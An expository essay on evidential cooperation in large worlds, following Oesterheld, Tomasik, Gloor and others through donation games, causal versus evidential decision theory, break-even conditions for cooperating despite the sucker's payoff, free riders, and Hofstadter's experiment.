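# Whether to adopt a collective utility function when cooperation may be exploited

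## What is the choice between one's own utility function and a collective one?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent acts to maximise the expected value of that number. If one outcome has a utility of 10 and another a utility of 0, an even chance of either is worth 5, and the agent prefers that gamble to a certain outcome worth 4. The numbers can represent anything the agent wants, from money in its own bank account to the absence of suffering in the world. An agent that follows only its own function helps other agents when it shares their goals or when they can help it in return.

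An agent can maximise its own utility function or a collective one, which is a weighted sum of several agents' utility functions. If all of these agents maximise the collective function, each can get more of what it originally wanted than if each had pursued its own goals alone. If only some do, they give up some of what they wanted to advance other agents' goals and may get nothing in return.

The literature on this choice mostly concerns distant agents, which cannot communicate with, observe or causally affect one another, for instance because no signal can travel between their parts of the universe. Caspar Oesterheld made the case for cooperation between such agents at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He called it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), but later authors mostly call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

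### The donation game

Oesterheld begins with a thought experiment adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who ran a similar game with friends and colleagues and wrote about it in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each must reply C for "cooperate" or D for "defect", without communicating with the others. Replying C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the 19 other players, while replying D adds $5 to the sender's own. Every player cares only about her own bank balance, and they play only once.

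| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| You defect | $43 | $5 |

If *m* of the other players cooperate, C pays 2*m* dollars and D pays 2*m* + 5. Defection pays $5 more whatever *m* is, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy, and the textbook advice is to defect. But if all twenty players defect, they get $5 each, when they could have got $38 each by all cooperating. The game is a many-player version of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

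The $0 that goes to a lone cooperator is the sucker's payoff, what an agent gets when it cooperates and the other side does not. Her cooperation raises the payoff of each of the 19 defectors from $5 to $7. They profit from her without having planned anything against her, and that is enough to count as exploitation here. With twenty players, how a cooperator fares depends on how many others cooperate. She would get $5 if everyone defected, compared with $4 if two others join her in cooperating and $6 if three do.

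### Why distant agents cannot enforce a bargain

People often get out of such dilemmas through contracts, reputations and the threat of retaliation, all of which work by causally influencing what the other party does. Oesterheld points out that ordinary cooperation between two self-interested parties depends on repetition, because my choice has to influence yours and yours has to influence my next one. It also depends on observation, because nobody can reward or punish behaviour they don't see. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) draws on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas to recommend offering cooperation first and withdrawing it for a while if the other side does not reciprocate. An agent that never learns what the other side did can offer cooperation first, but it cannot tell when to withdraw it.

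Tomasik also estimates how distance limits bargaining. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If its inhabitants sent representatives as radio signals to a congress at the centre, the most distant ones would travel for 55 million years, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. A trillion years would allow roughly 10,000 rounds of talks, though he notes that the expansion of space might lower the figure. Verification is harder, because the inhabitants of a galaxy who had broken the agreement could destroy the inspectors, and it is unclear who would stop them.

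The agents discussed so far can reach one another, but the universe may well extend far beyond the part we can observe. Lukas Gloor explains in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to reduce suffering, that light from further out has not had time to reach us since the big bang. ECL rests on the premise, given in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), that a universe that large probably contains vast numbers of civilisations, and some of their members resemble humans so closely that what humans do is evidence about what they do. No one on Earth can make a deal with these beings, so any cooperation with them has to rely on this resemblance.

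### How correlated decisions could replace enforcement

If the other 19 players in a donation game are exact copies of you, in exactly the same circumstances, and people decide deterministically, then all of you must make the same decision. You still have no causal influence on the others, but your payoff can only be $38 or $5. The $43 and $0 in the table are impossible because they require copies to decide differently.

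Oesterheld then allows small differences between the players. One may have forgotten a childhood memory, another may be better at basketball, and their letters may arrive in different fonts. These differences don't affect the reasoning about C and D, so the players will still very probably agree. The correlation weakens as the differences grow and begin to affect that reasoning. Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion by assuming that all the players are rational and the problem has one rational answer. If so, whatever answer one player reaches by reasoning, the others will reach too. He compared this to pupils dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. He used the term "superrationality" for the idea that similar reasoners should cooperate because they will probably choose alike.

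Whether this is a good argument depends on how an agent ought to evaluate her acts. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she judges an act only by what it causes. Her letter doesn't affect the other players' choices, so she treats *m* as fixed, though unknown, and defects for the extra $5, even against her own copies. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she judges an act by what it is evidence for. Against copies, she should expect $38 if she cooperates and $5 if she defects, so she cooperates. Against players who resemble her less, whether she cooperates depends on how strongly their choices correlate with hers. Several newer rivals of CDT also favour cooperation with sufficiently similar agents, so superrationality does not require EDT.

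Causal decision theory (CDT) has many defenders. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave behind a second box holding a smaller sum. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since the large sum is already in the closed box or not. Oesterheld, who rejects CDT, reports a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. Anyone who favours taking both has little reason to go further with ECL. The argument also limits who can take part, because *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that causal decision theorists will not cooperate with agents they cannot interact with, and that others would be foolish to cooperate with them. Two evidential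 decision makers, however, can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision.

A common objection is that acting on correlations leads to absurd choices in other cases. Oesterheld discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A gene makes its carriers prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum, while the gum protects against abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, compared with 8% and 11% among everyone else. One should therefore chew gum, but because chewing is evidence of having the gene, an agent that naively followed the evidence would abstain.

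One reply is that the two correlations have different sources. In the gum case a gene influences the decision, while in the donation game several players reason in the same way. Some decision theories treat these cases differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating. Another reply is that even EDT may recommend chewing. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it, so someone who has read the study and decides by applying EDT to it may learn nothing about her genes from her decision. I think the first reply is the stronger defence of superrationality, though it abandons the idea that any kind of correlation is enough.

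Gloor notes in his introduction for CLR that each party would still like to be the only defector, even when their decisions are correlated. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who concludes that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate except Dennis. The other players have no reason to care about Dennis in particular, but they share his pattern of reasoning, so a player called Dana will conclude that everyone should cooperate except Dana. Similarly, an agent that only pretends to help, or that spends its effort on how to cheat, has to expect the same from the agents it correlates with.

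Oesterheld does not claim that much of this applies to everyday life. He writes that even if he received Hofstadter's letter, he would not regard his own decision as determining the others' with near certainty. On Earth we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. A player who already knows how the other 19 voted, for example, learns nothing more about them from her own vote. Distant agents have no such evidence about one another. Because they are isolated, they cannot punish each other, and each agent's own decision is one of its few clues to what the others will do.

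### What makes trade possible

Correlation between agents does not by itself give any of them a reason to act differently. They must also be able to gain by serving each other's goals. If every agent in the universe had the same goal, each could keep pursuing it, and apart from some coordination problems, they would have nothing to trade.

Oesterheld gives the following example. You care only about reducing involuntary suffering, and where you live there is very little of it left. You can go on reducing it, which adds 1 unit to your utility and to that of other suffering reducers. Or you can found a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which adds 100 units to the utility of superrational agents elsewhere who care about other things as well. Looked at in isolation, the second option is worthless to you. But somewhere there may be an agent who cares above all about art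 and whose world is already full of it. In the same world people suffer from war and loneliness, which she could relieve at little cost to what she values. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help goes along with hers, and you get far more from her help than the 1 unit you gave up. (The example assumes that one can compare utility across agents, which is a difficulty of its own.)

The gain from trade is the amount each side benefits in this way, measured by its own original utility function. It often comes from diminishing returns, as it does here. The first efforts towards a goal achieve the most, and once an agent has made them, its resources may do more good for someone else's goal. Tomasik illustrates the same mechanism with two factions that compete for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them.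 If each side has a 50% chance of total victory, worth 100, then fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If they instead agree to remove the suffering animals the ecologists care about least and to keep some copies of everything, each side might get 60 for certain.

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet before it can gain from cooperation with distant agents:

1. It cares to some extent about states of the world, and not only about its own experiences or its own conduct.
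2. It cares about what happens in the regions where other cooperators might be.
3. Other cooperators can work out what it values in enough detail.
4. They have some power to serve those values.
5. When everyone cooperates in this way, everyone is better off than without cooperation.

The first two conditions exclude a pure egoist and someone whose ethics consists entirely of rules for her own behaviour. Oesterheld thinks few people are like that, since most who follow rules against killing or lying also want less killing and lying in general. The fifth condition can fail even between agents with very different goals. Tomasik describes an agent with increasing returns, which values a quantity of matter *M* at *M*². Half the matter for certain is worth *M*²/4 to this agent, and a 50% chance of all of it is worth *M*²/2, so it would rather gamble than share. He suspects such agents are rare.

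The list does not require agents to help each other in pairs. In another of Oesterheld's games, six players stand in a circle, and each chooses between giving $5 to the next player (cooperating) and giving herself $2 (defecting). No player can repay the one who gives to her, but if all six reason alike, they get $5 each by cooperating and $2 each by defecting. An agent may therefore have reason to help cooperators who could never help it, because its decision correlates with the decisions of others who can.

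### From cooperating to a collective utility function

In the donation game, it is obvious what it means for two players to do the same thing, because both choose between the same two letters. Distant agents face different choices, with different resources and knowledge. The suffering reducer has to decide whether to found a society, and the art lover has to decide whether to relieve suffering. If one of them gives up a tenth of her resources for others, it isn't clear what she can infer from that about the other.

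Oesterheld's solution is to give all the cooperators one criterion that each can apply to her own circumstances. If the participants have utility functions *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, the collective utility function is

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where the weights λ determine how much each participant's goals count. He calls this a compromise utility function, and later authors write of a multiverse-wide compromise utility function, or MCUF. By maximising *u*\*, the suffering reducer may end up founding a society while the art lover works to end a war, and they are nevertheless following the same policy. How to choose the weights so that everyone gains is a problem in itself.

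Oesterheld writes that an agent should "effectively adopt a new utility function". The suffering reducer acts on the new function without coming to value art herself. In principle, if she follows EDT, she should calculate the expected value of her original utility function under each available strategy and choose the strategy that scores highest. Oesterheld considers this calculation infeasible when the agents' situations differ so much, so he introduces the collective function as a workable substitute. Her original function therefore remains the test of whether adopting the new one was a success. Tomasik similarly says that compromise in general can be worthwhile for people who give no moral weight to what the other side wants. The argument also doesn't depend on the goals being good. Oesterheld applies it to twenty sadists who play the donation game for hours of torture, and concludes that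 they should cooperate too.

In the donation game, a player's original utility function and the collective one can lead to opposite choices. If all twenty players have equal weight, the collective function is the total amount of money paid out. A reply of C adds $38 to that total and a reply of D adds $5, whatever anyone else does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy under the collective function, whereas defection was dominant under each player's original function. Now suppose that one player adopts the collective function and the other 19 do not. She cooperates, and the total rises from $100 to $133. This is a better outcome by the collective function, but a worse one by her original function, because her own payout falls from $5 to $0. Under the collective function, she will never have a reason to stop cooperating. Before adopting it, she therefore has to judge, by her original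 function, whether enough of the others are likely to adopt it too.

### Three answers

Writers on this question for distant agents mostly agree that superrationality is sound in principle, but they disagree about how much an actual agent should act on it.

Oesterheld argues for fully adopting the collective utility function. To obtain all the gains from trade, he writes, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, with no extra weight on their own. He presents this as a first attempt and says that many of the questions it raises need much more research.

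In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 post he labels highly speculative, Gloor accepts that under ideal conditions all participants would follow the same collective utility function. He considers it too laborious and error-prone for humans to consult such a function for every decision, so he proposes simple rules that approximate it. One example is to help the values of other cooperators when they benefit considerably and one gives up little, and not to harm those values for a small gain. He admits that this rule is vague and would capture much less than the maximum gain, but he doubts whether people who attempt something more ambitious would get enough of the details right to gain anything at all.

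The third answer is to keep the original function. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts that in theory any human should take part in ECL. But he concludes that in practice an agent's collective function should probably not differ from its original one. He argues that the agent knows too little about the values of those it correlates with, and that trying to help them is far more likely to make it a "sucker" than to benefit it. Buhler wrote this in June 2023 and published it later with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. By then he thought Anthony DiGiovanni had made the same case better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, extends the doubt from humans to early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

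## When does cooperation pay despite the risk of the sucker's payoff?

An agent that cooperates gives something up for certain, but it gains evidence that agents who reason the same way are cooperating too. Oesterheld works out how strong this evidence must be for cooperation to be worthwhile in a two-agent game, and his condition can be extended to games with more agents.

### The break-even condition for two agents

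Suppose two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate by giving the other a benefit *b* or defect by keeping a smaller amount *c*. An agent that cooperates therefore gives up *c*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates if you defect.

If you cooperate, you get *b* when the other cooperates and nothing when it defects, which is the sucker's payoff. Your expected payoff is

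P(C|C) × *b*.

If you defect, you keep *c* whatever happens, and you get *b* as well if the other cooperates. Your expected payoff is

P(C|D) × *b* + *c*.

Cooperation is better when the payoff from cooperating is larger than the payoff from defecting. Subtracting P(C|D) × *b* from both gives

(P(C|C) − P(C|D)) × *b* > *c*,

and therefore

*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

The correlation strength is P(C|C) − P(C|D), or how much likelier the other agent is to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. Between perfect copies it is 1, so cooperating is better whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. In Oesterheld's example, the other agent is 80% likely to do whatever you do, so P(C|C) is 0.8, P(C|D) is 0.2, and the correlation strength is 0.6. Cooperating is then better on average only if the benefit is more than 5/3 of the cost. If each agent can either keep $3 or give it up so that the other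 gets a larger sum, that sum has to be more than $5. If it is $6, you get $4.80 on average by cooperating and $4.20 by defecting.

| P(C\|C) | P(C\|D) | Correlation strength | Chance of the sucker's payoff if you cooperate | Benefit must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 × cost |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20% | 1.67 × cost |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 70% | 4 × cost |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 10% | 100 × cost |

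Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability 0.3 if she cooperates and 0.05 if she defects. A cooperator then gets the sucker's payoff 70% of the time, but cooperating still has the higher expected payoff if the benefit is more than four times the cost *c*. If the benefit is five times the cost, and the sucker's payoff counts as zero, cooperating is worth 1.5*c* on average and defecting 1.25*c*. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89, she gets the sucker's payoff only 10% of the time when she cooperates, but the benefit has to be more than a hundred times the cost, because the other agent would have helped her 89% of the time even if she had defected.

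The chance of exploitation doesn't affect whether cooperation is worthwhile, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by *c* whether or not the other agent reciprocates. In return, it raises the probability of receiving *b*. A forecast that most others will defect, or that nearly all will cooperate, is therefore not in itself a reason to do the same. The forecast of defection is a reason to defect only if it is also evidence that the others' decisions have little to do with the agent's own.

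The chance of exploitation does matter in games where what a player gives up by cooperating depends on the other's choice. The letter Hofstadter sent to his friends, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), uses different payoffs from Oesterheld's adaptation. Two cooperators get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player nothing. Defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so cooperation pays if 3 × P(C|C) is greater than 1 + 4 × P(C|D). If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, cooperating is worth $1.50 and defecting $1.40. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the correlation strength is again 0.4, but cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting $3. In this game, the prospect of exploiting others tips the balance towards defection. If a lone cooperator lost far more than a lone defector gained, a high chance of exploitation would count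 against cooperating.

For distant agents, it is more natural to assume that cooperating requires a fixed sacrifice. A civilisation loses what it spends on other agents' goals whatever those agents do, and they can't make that loss larger or smaller.

### From two agents to many

In the donation game, replying C costs the sender $5 in total, but her decision is evidence about all 19 other players. If the correlation strength with each of them is *r*, she should expect 19*r* more of them to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, and each cooperator adds $2 to her payoff. She should therefore cooperate if 38*r* is greater than 5, or *r* is above about 0.13. With a single opponent, no correlation would be strong enough, because she would give up $5 to gain at most $2.

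Having more opponents doesn't strengthen the case for cooperating in Hofstadter's original version. A defector there gains something from each opponent separately, so the gain from defecting grows as fast as the evidential benefit of cooperating, and the condition for cooperating is the same with 19 opponents as with one. The situation of distant agents is closer to the donation game, because a civilisation makes one sacrifice, and its decision is evidence about every civilisation that reasons in the same way.

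The players in these games all want money, but *Babyeater's dilemma*, a post by Giles on the forum LessWrong, deals with civilisations that want different things. Humanity has worked out its own utility function and simulated how alien civilisations develop. It concludes that any civilisation as advanced as itself is equally likely to end up with each of ten utility functions. The best strategy for each function scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the other nine. A compromise strategy scores 3 by all ten. The civilisations are too far apart to interact, but each cares about distant worlds as much as its own and adds up the scores of all of them.

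A civilisation that switches from its own best strategy to the compromise loses 7, because its world now scores 3 instead of 10 by its original function. What it gains when another civilisation switches depends on that civilisation's values. There is a one in ten chance that the other has the same function, so that its world was already scoring 10, and a nine in ten chance that its world was scoring 1. On average, then, the other world was contributing

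0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The compromise raises this to 3, a gain of 1.1 from every other civilisation that switches. Six others would bring a gain of 6.6, which is less than the loss of 7, and seven would bring 7.7. At least seven others have to switch to make up for the loss.

In Giles's example of ten worlds, each expects a total score of 19 if they all follow their own best strategies and 30 if they all compromise. The 19 is correct if every world has a different utility function, because each then gets 10 at home and 1 from each of the nine others. If the other nine have random utility functions, each world expects 10 + 9 × 1.9 = 27.1 without a compromise, so universal compromise gains it 2.9 rather than 11.

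A commenter on the post noted that the compromise has to score more than 1.9 by everyone's function to be worth having. If it scores only slightly more, a great many civilisations have to join. With a compromise that scored 2, each civilisation would lose 8 by switching and gain 0.1 for every other that switched, so more than 80 others would have to join for it to benefit overall.

So far we have assumed that the others either switch or don't. If there are *N* other civilisations and the correlation strength with each is *r*, a civilisation that switches should expect *N* × *r* more of them to switch than if it had kept its own strategy. Switching is worthwhile if *N* × *r* × 1.1 is greater than 7. At a correlation strength of 0.01, this takes at least 637 other civilisations, provided that those with the same values are no more likely to follow than the rest.

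Oesterheld thinks the real number of correlated agents is far larger. If there are "only" a billion, he writes, and one's own cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, one can expect 10 million more cooperators. With Giles's scores, they would bring a gain of 11 million, against a loss of 7.

Oesterheld distinguishes a large number of nearly independent small chances from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that it seems to outweigh the near certainty that he will not deliver it. Many people distrust arguments like the stranger's, which multiply a tiny probability by a huge number. But if each draw from a box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a blue ball, someone who draws very many balls can be confident of getting some blue ones.

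The reply assumes independence. A correlation strength of 0.01 could also mean a 1% chance that all billion others decide as the agent does and a 99% chance that the agent's decision has no bearing on any of them. The average is the same, but in that case the agent will almost certainly give up 7 and get nothing. Uncertainty about whether the whole theory of correlated decisions is right has this all-or-nothing form, unlike uncertainty about how closely the agent resembles any particular alien.

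Another commenter on *Babyeater's dilemma* denies that the correlation is strong enough. Two calculators will agree on a product because the calculation is simple, but humans choose a strategy through an extremely complex process, and a difference of a few bits could reverse the outcome. The commenter sees no reason to expect the same process elsewhere unless something powerful copies or models human decisions, and adds that some of the aliens may be causal decision theorists who would defect regardless. The commenter concludes that humanity should keep to its own best strategy.

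This is a good argument against near certainty that distant agents will decide alike. It is weaker against a correlation strength of 0.01, because two processes can differ in most details and still provide weak evidence about each other. But nobody has measured the correlation strength. If it were one in a million, Giles's example would need more than six million civilisations, and if it were zero, no number would be enough.

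All of these calculations also assume that utilities add across worlds, so that the millionth participant adds as much value as the first. Oesterheld calls a utility function additive if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, is additive. If someone wants the multiverse to contain at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, their utility function is not additive, because a second proof adds nothing. Average utilitarianism isn't additive either, and a concern for biodiversity may not be.

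Oesterheld considers the assumption natural for distant agents, whose actions don't interact, and he suspects that most people who care about the multiverse have mostly additive values. The assumption matters most when large numbers of participants make up for weak correlation. An agent that cares a great deal about the first thousand worlds full of art, and hardly at all about any more, would gain little more from a billion participants than from a thousand.

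### Free riders

Many agents have probably never heard of superrationality, so Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of them do not correlate with us. He argues that it doesn't matter if we inadvertently benefit them, because the decision to cooperate depends only on the number of agents whose cooperation correlates with ours.

In the calculation behind this claim there are *n* superrational agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each can either produce *c* for its own goals or produce *b* for each of *k* randomly chosen superrational agents. If all of them choose to help, each act of help has a *k*/*n* chance of reaching any given agent. With *n* such acts she expects to receive

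*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*,

so cooperation pays if *kb* is greater than *c*. The number of cooperators cancels out, and the number of defectors never enters the calculation.

Oesterheld assumes that all the help goes to superrational agents, so none of it is lost to free riders. Suppose instead that each cooperator helps *k* individuals drawn at random from the whole population, and that cooperators make up a share *s* of it. A cooperator then expects to receive only *s* × *kb*, where *b* is the benefit of each act of help, because the rest of the help goes to free riders. If one agent in 10,000 cooperates and each helps one individual, the benefit has to be more than 10,000 times the cost for cooperation to pay, even though the cooperators' decisions are perfectly correlated.

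Oesterheld's claim does hold when a cooperator serves a value system rather than an individual. If she reduces suffering in her own world, every agent anywhere who wants less suffering gets more of what it wants. This includes agents who never cooperate, and their benefit leaves no less for the others. Giles's compromise works this way, since it scores 3 by each function no matter how many civilisations have that function or how many of them cooperate.

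Cooperation is also worth the risk when cooperators can direct their help to one another. Oesterheld recommends excluding agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, because cooperators have nothing to fear from a rule that excludes only non-cooperators. Stricter rules are risky, because an agent that looks for a rule to exclude other cooperators to its own advantage has to expect them to look for rules that exclude it.

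But distant agents cannot check who cooperates, so they can only estimate which values are common among cooperators and serve those. If they include values that only non-cooperators hold, they spend resources on goals whose supporters will do nothing for them, and the share of cooperators begins to matter again. So whether free riders are harmless depends on how well cooperators can identify each other's values.

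### Cheating and negative correlation

Someone who cooperates because she expects to be repaid has a reason to fake it if convincing her partner that she has done her part takes less effort than doing it. She also has no reason to help in secret. Oesterheld argues that neither problem arises with distant agents, because no one is watching and the only gain from cooperating is the evidence it gives her about others who think the same way.

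The break-even condition also applies to the decision to cheat. An agent that cheats avoids the sacrifice of cooperating, but its decision is evidence that others are cheating too. This lowers the benefit it can expect from their cooperation, by an amount that depends on how strongly decisions to cheat are correlated. If the idea of cheating occurs to every cooperator, the correlation is about as strong as it was for cooperating, and cheating gains nothing. If an agent thinks of an excuse that hardly anyone else would, its cheating is evidence only about the few who would. Oesterheld's reply, as with Dennis and Dana, is that self-serving excuses resemble each other even when their details differ. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how agents think and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

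Cooperation could also do harm if some distant agents were more likely to defect when you cooperate. Oesterheld doubts that many such agents exist. Suppose you believe that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered the argument for cooperation accept it, and then you learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would presumably raise your estimate a little. To lower it, you would need some reason to think that the others tend to do the opposite. A few agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason why evolution would have produced many of them.

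He also doesn't think an agent could benefit by making itself negatively correlated with the others, so that they cooperate when it defects. The agent would have to find out what the others do and then do the opposite, which would also commit it to cooperating when they defect. If its decisions were uncorrelated with theirs to begin with, it might as well defect. If the decisions were positively correlated, the others would probably make the same change to themselves.

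He also gives a mathematical argument, in which each agent's decision is a variable that equals 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The covariance of two such variables is positive if the agents tend to decide alike and negative if they tend to differ, and it always lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Any number of agents can be perfectly positively correlated with each other, but if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. Because of constraints like this, the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

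In a group of 101 agents, an average member's covariances with the other hundred therefore add up to at least −1/4, but they can add up to as much as 25. Someone who doesn't know whether the correlations are positive or negative has much more at stake if they are positive, and Oesterheld takes this as a prudential reason to act as if they were. He adds that the details, and whether the argument works at all, depend on how likely one considers each pattern of correlations.

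The limit still allows a population to split into two halves, where agents in the same half always make the same choice and agents in different halves always make opposite choices. An agent's decision then tells it almost nothing about the total number of cooperators, because about as many agents choose the opposite as choose the same. The case against this pattern has to rest on Oesterheld's more informal point that reversed reasoning is likely to be rare.

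### How people decide in such games

Hofstadter had twenty friends choose whether to cooperate or defect for real money, and he expected a majority to cooperate. His letter explained that each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. Each cooperator earned $3 from each of the five other cooperators, or $15. Each defector earned $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the thirteen other defectors, or $43. The cooperators each earned $4 less than if everyone had defected. At least eight people had to cooperate for each cooperator to earn more than $19.

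Hofstadter asked the players for their reasons. The physicist Sidney Nagel said he had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Chris Morgan decided to cooperate by flipping a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner cooperated because he did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

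Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that everyone was having the same thoughts as he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven players would cooperate. This forecast was excellent. But he then treated the number as fixed, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. He used his inclinations as evidence about the other players but did not use his decision in the same way.

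In Hofstadter's trial, 30% of the players cooperated, but that figure doesn't measure how strongly their decisions were correlated. The reasons they gave are more informative. Oesterheld holds that if you do something only because of a certain consideration, you learn nothing about people who don't know or care about that consideration. A player who cooperated on superrational grounds would therefore have learned very little about someone who flipped a coin or worried about his reputation. Hofstadter later wished he had included a paragraph stressing the players' rationality. That might have persuaded more of them to follow his argument, though one small group of his friends, playing once, is weak evidence about that.

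Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) had people play the prisoner's dilemma and, in some rounds, told them what the other player had chosen. 97% of players defected when they learned that the other had defected, 84% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they knew nothing. If players had simply weighted the two possibilities by their likelihood, the last figure would have fallen between 84% and 97%. Oesterheld takes these results from a later summary by Pothos and colleagues.

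Superrationality can explain why players cooperated less when they knew the other player's choice. Once a player knows that choice, P(C|C) and P(C|D) become equal, so the correlation strength falls to zero and she has no superrational reason to cooperate. Kindness and concern for reputation explain the pattern less well. They should make people cooperate more when they know the other player has cooperated than when they don't know her choice, yet the cooperation rate was 16% when they knew and 37% when they didn't. The rate was 3% when they knew the other player had defected, and the small rise from 3% to 16% suggests that some players returned a favour.

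According to Oesterheld, the standard explanation is that people are irrational. A player who doesn't know the other's choice may, for instance, never consider the two cases separately, and so not notice that she would defect in both. The three percentages are consistent with both this explanation and superrational reasoning, since both predict that people will cooperate less once they know the other's choice. Oesterheld also mentions a study by Fischer (2009), in which people were more likely to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if they thought it likelier that their opponent would choose as they did. This fits superrationality, but people who have already decided to cooperate may also tend to expect the same of others.

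On balance, he believes that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday situations. This means that the decisions of those who do cooperate on superrational grounds correlate only weakly with the average person's. In the many-agent condition, *N* should therefore include only agents who take the argument seriously, not everyone who happens to cooperate.

### If one's choice changes nothing elsewhere

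A causal decision theorist accepts the algebra of the break-even condition but gives the other agent's cooperation the same probability *p* whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth *p* × *b* and defecting *p* × *b* + *c*. Defecting is better by exactly *c*, however many agents there are, which is Nagel's reason for defecting in mathematical form.

No experiment could settle the dispute. If an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself and both do well, the causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so the agent would have done even better by defecting. Oesterheld, following Yudkowsky, explains that the two sides agree about the results of the option an agent chooses and disagree only about the results of the option it rejects.

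Not every theory in the causal tradition recommends defection. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* mentions variants of causal decision theory by Wolfgang Spohn and Roland Poellinger under which identical agents should cooperate. Even an ordinary causal decision theorist would want to commit today to cooperating with copies made of her tomorrow, since her commitment would cause theirs. Oesterheld notes that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of the theorist, so she would have reason to cooperate with a great many future agents. He considers this a weaker version of his argument because it doesn't extend to civilisations that already exist elsewhere, and because near-copies will mostly share her goals, which leaves less to trade.

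Another argument addresses people who lean towards causal decision theory (CDT) without being certain of it. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent who is uncertain whether CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) is correct should hedge. If much more is at stake according to one theory, she should choose what is best by that theory, unless she considers the other vastly more probable. The paper then argues that for an altruistic agent, correlated decision-makers raise the stakes under EDT and leave them unchanged under CDT. If there are enough correlated agents, she should act on EDT even if she thinks CDT considerably more likely to be true.

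Suppose an agent in Giles's example gives EDT a probability of 10% and CDT 90%. Under either theory, she loses 7 by switching to the compromise. Under EDT she also gains 1.1 for each additional participant she should expect, and under CDT she gains nothing. On average she gains 0.11 per participant, so she needs 64 of them to break even instead of seven. In general, the probability she gives to EDT multiplies the correlation strength. This makes cooperation between two agents much harder to justify. With Oesterheld's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the benefit would have to be nearly 17 times the loss rather than 5/3. But in a very large universe, needing about ten times as many participants hardly matters. Oesterheld cites a similar argument by Johannes Treutlein (2017), who concludes that if the universe is large enough, EDT and other non-causal theories dominate the calculation of an agent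 who is uncertain between theories.

One objection is that the argument proves too much, since with 10 million additional participants, Giles's numbers would favour switching even for someone who gave EDT a probability of one in a million. This is much closer to Pascal's mugging than weak correlation was. Oesterheld's box of coloured balls doesn't answer this objection, because the chances are no longer independent. If CDT is correct, one's choice brings no participants. MacAskill and colleagues limit their principle to probabilities that are not very different, which excludes this case. The limit protects their argument, but it means the argument gives a convinced causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate.

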